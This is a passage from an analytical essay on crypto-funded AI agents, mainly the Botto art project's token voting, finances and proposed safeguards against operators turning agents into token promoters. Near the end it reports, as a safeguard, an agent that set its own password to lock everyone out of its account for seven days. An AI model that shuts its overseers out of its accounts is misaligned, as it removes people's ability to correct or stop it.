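Klingemann and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than 5,000 people had evaluated Botto's images. A later, undated count in *Could this be the most influential AI artist ever?* gives 7,567 members who had voted at some point. Far fewer seem to vote in an ordinary week. MannyBotto's *BIP-100* (2026), a plan to let large holders lend out their voting points, aimed to add 500 wallets and double the average number of weekly voters. If the new wallets accounted for the whole increase, the average before the plan was at most about 500.

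Points are also concentrated. The early proposal had described voting points as growing only logarithmically, which made it hard for one large holder to decide the outcome. By 2026 one staked BOTTO gave one point, and the forum version of Botto's *BIP-95* warned that a large enough holder could effectively decide the weekly sale alone. *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed limiting each wallet to 100,000 points on any one image. Holders defeated the cap in a vote weighted by staked tokens, so the holders it would have restricted had the most say.

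BIP-100 reports that many large holders avoid using their full voting power because doing so would undermine Botto's standing as an independent artist. But it also reports "vote dumping" by others, which can leave smaller holders with no real say.

Votes on the project's rules and budget are public, and Botto's *Snapshot Votes* sets a quorum of 500,000 BOTTO. Participation fell well before it came near that minimum:

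| Date | Proposal | BOTTO voted | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More liquidity for BOTTO, and a wallet for Botto itself | 13.1 million | 26.2% |
| October 2025 | Rewards for reputation | 5.1 million | Nearly 100% |
| March 2026 | Minimum auction price of 1 ether | 3.1 million | 51.2% |
| May 2026 | Test of Botto choosing its own work | 3.3 million | 100% |
| June 2026 | Lending of voting points | 3.0 million | 100% |

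The April 2025 vote is the closest these holders came to choosing between the agent and its token. In *BIP-78*, MannyBotto (2025) proposed giving 15% of revenue to BOTTO's liquidity and 5% to a wallet that an AI agent would eventually control. Holders rejected this, then approved MannyBotto's *BIP-78 v2* (2025), which gave 20% to liquidity and nothing to the wallet. This looks like a preference for the token, but 20% was the existing share, and some holders may have doubted that an AI was ready to manage money.

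### How Botto pays its bills

Botto's first two works sold for about $325,000 and $430,000, but by April 2023 a new one sold for just under $14,000, according to Fortune (2023). In early 2026 holders narrowly approved a minimum price of 1 ether, which MannyBotto had presented in *BIP-93* as a way to protect the works' "perceived value" in a slow market. The margin was about 70,000 tokens, so one more opponent with 100,000 staked could have reversed the result.

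A proposal posted on Botto's forum in 2025 put the treasury at about 610 ether, worth $2.8 million, and annual spending at around $1 million. If every weekly work sold for 1 ether, the treasury's half would come to about 22 ether a year, or $100,000 at the same ether price. The project would need much higher prices, other sales or money from its token to keep spending at that rate.

The same proposal planned to sell up to 6 million BOTTO tokens to chosen partners for at least $1 each, though its own figures imply a market price of about 26 cents. Roughly $750,000 worth of BOTTO was available for getting the token listed on a large exchange. The project would also spend half its revenue on BOTTO for members' rewards, partly to give the token a "refreshed narrative". BIP-100 confirms that the project now pays voters in BOTTO.

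ai16z's partners had argued for their plans in similar terms, and at Botto too the token shows up more clearly in the finances than in the agent's output. The difference is that Botto kept making and selling art throughout, and buybacks were part of its published design from the start. The record can't show whether the art would have been better or more varied without BOTTO, but it does show that a speculative token and a steady mission can coexist for more than four years.

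### Agents that work without a token

Changpeng Zhao, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Binance, has argued that not every agent needs its own cryptocurrency. Agents on Virtuals can already operate without one. Coin Bureau describes a set of services called EconomyOS that gives these agents a wallet, an identity, memory and access to computing. They can take jobs for USDC and accept very small payments through x402, a method for charging for individual requests online.

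The owner still has to pay for the agent until customer fees cover its costs. Otto AI, one of the platform's busier services, earned an average of about 32 cents a job. At that rate, an agent that costs $500 a month in models and servers would need nearly 1,600 jobs a month to break even. A token can raise money before the agent has customers, which is the best practical argument for issuing one. The owner could instead use savings, a grant or outside investment, as Walters was trying to do when he gave up ElizaOS's token.

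Agents can also manage money their users already have. Four of the ten investment agents that Yu and colleagues examined drew their funds from individual users' wallets. One of these, Giza, managed about $6.9 million in November 2025, roughly 50 times what remained in ai16z's treasury. The four may still have tokens, since Yu and colleagues classified projects by where the money came from, but they don't need to sell a token to receive their users' deposits.

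| Source of money | Example | Who can redirect the agent | Pressure that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token launch | Axelrod | Operator; holders can complain or sell | Promote the token |
| Fees for jobs in USDC | Tokenless agent on Virtuals | Operator; customers choose the jobs and can leave | Complete many cheap jobs, even poor ones |
| Users' own wallets | TrueNorth | Operator; each user must approve trades | Encourage trading, if the operator earns fees from it |
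| Organizers' own money | Alpha Arena | Organizers | Attract publicity |

Removing the token leaves the operator in control of the agent's instructions in every row. The operator is then hurt by losing customers rather than token holders, and a customer who leaves after a bad job is at least reacting to the work. But customers can be poor judges, particularly of financial advice. Removing the token also eliminates only one conflict of interest, since a sponsor can still pay the agent to promote something.

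### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The refundable 60 Days launch on Virtuals lets a founder who has lost interest walk away instead of promoting the token. According to LeoDex, founders can also receive up to $5,000 in USDC every 30 days, which reduces their need for a high token price during the trial. Sixty days is short, though. Luna had performed for six months before its token launched, and it worked for other token projects only after that. To judge whether trials help, researchers would need to know how many founders walked away and what share of their money buyers got back.

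**Longer lockups** aim to lengthen the operator's time horizon. *Spirit Protocol* (Goldstein, Kogan and Pye, 2025) describes a network for AI artists in which the human artist and the agent's wallet each get a quarter of the agent's tokens, locked for 12 months. If the agent is inactive for 60 days, the contracts stop releasing tokens, so the artist's reward depends on continued work as well as time. But engaging with a community counts as activity, so an agent that only promoted its token might qualify. Any two of the protocol's three founders can also make upgrades during the first phases. The design is still a plan, and it would be evidence for longer lockups only if its agents stayed closer to their missions than similar agents with shorter ones.

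**Separating votes from trading.** Goldstein and colleagues let holders of the network's token decide shared rules, while holders of each agent's own token decide matters such as its creative direction. This keeps holders of other agents' tokens out of an artist's decisions, but speculators can still buy either kind of vote. Botto's reputation points separate voting from trading further because members earn them through activity. In *BIP-83 (F): Reputation-based rewards*, hudsonsims.eth (2025) hoped the points would help smaller holders "earn their way into a greater say".

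Botto's rule that many voters outweigh one large voter has the same aim. But every user gets 100 points a week just for logging in, so one person with hundreds of wallets could pass as many voters unless the software detected them. BIP-100 instead lets large holders lend points to people they consider knowledgeable. It is easier to evaluate than most of these safeguards because it sets targets, such as persuading two of the top eight voters to take part.

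**Published instructions with a log of changes.** A dated public log of an agent's instructions would let everyone see when the operator turned a singer into a promoter, though it wouldn't prevent the change. Botto has a partial version. Klingemann may add image models or ways of writing prompts only at the start of a period, and the project must publish the changes. However, such rules work only if people follow them. In *BIP-103*, MannyBotto (2026) disclosed that the project had issued nine collections of voting passes without the holders' approval, and asked them to approve the passes afterward. A log of instructions would also miss changes that come from messages or stored memories, so the operator would need to publish samples of the model's input too.

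**Verifiable execution** would make it harder for an operator to secretly replace the agent's choices with their own. Botto's members have discussed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check that a computation followed a given program without seeing all its data. Such a proof could confirm that the taste model, rather than Klingemann, picked the week's 350 images. It would not show that the model's training had treated voters fairly, and a program written to promote a token could pass the same check.

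A simpler method is to lock people out. A speaker in another interview published by Verse describes an agent that created its own password so that nobody could use its account for seven days. That would stop the operator from posting by hand, but the speaker points out that somebody still designed the agent and chose its writing style.

### Why the two groups differ

Founders who issue a token may already differ from those who don't. Someone who enjoys publicity or has no paying customers has more reason to launch one. If tokenized agents turned out to promote themselves more, their founders' habits could explain it just as well as the token could. Botto also has advantages of its own, since an established artist designed it and it had a product to sell from its first month.

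Surviving projects are also easier to find and study, because they keep their websites and documentation current. A token leaves a public trail even if its project fails, but a tokenless agent that fails may leave no trail. Yu and colleagues could trace little of what the four agents in users' wallets did, because the agents' activity was spread over many private accounts. A list of known tokenless agents will therefore include too large a share of successes.

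Researchers could make a fairer comparison because an agent can work on Virtuals for months before launching a token. They could record what each agent did before its launch, as they can with Truth Terminal. They could then compare, for example, agents that launched tokens in March with similar ones that waited until September, using the months when only the first group had tokens. Founders would still choose when to launch, probably when their agent was attracting attention. But every agent in the study would belong to someone willing to issue a token, which removes the largest difference between the two groups.
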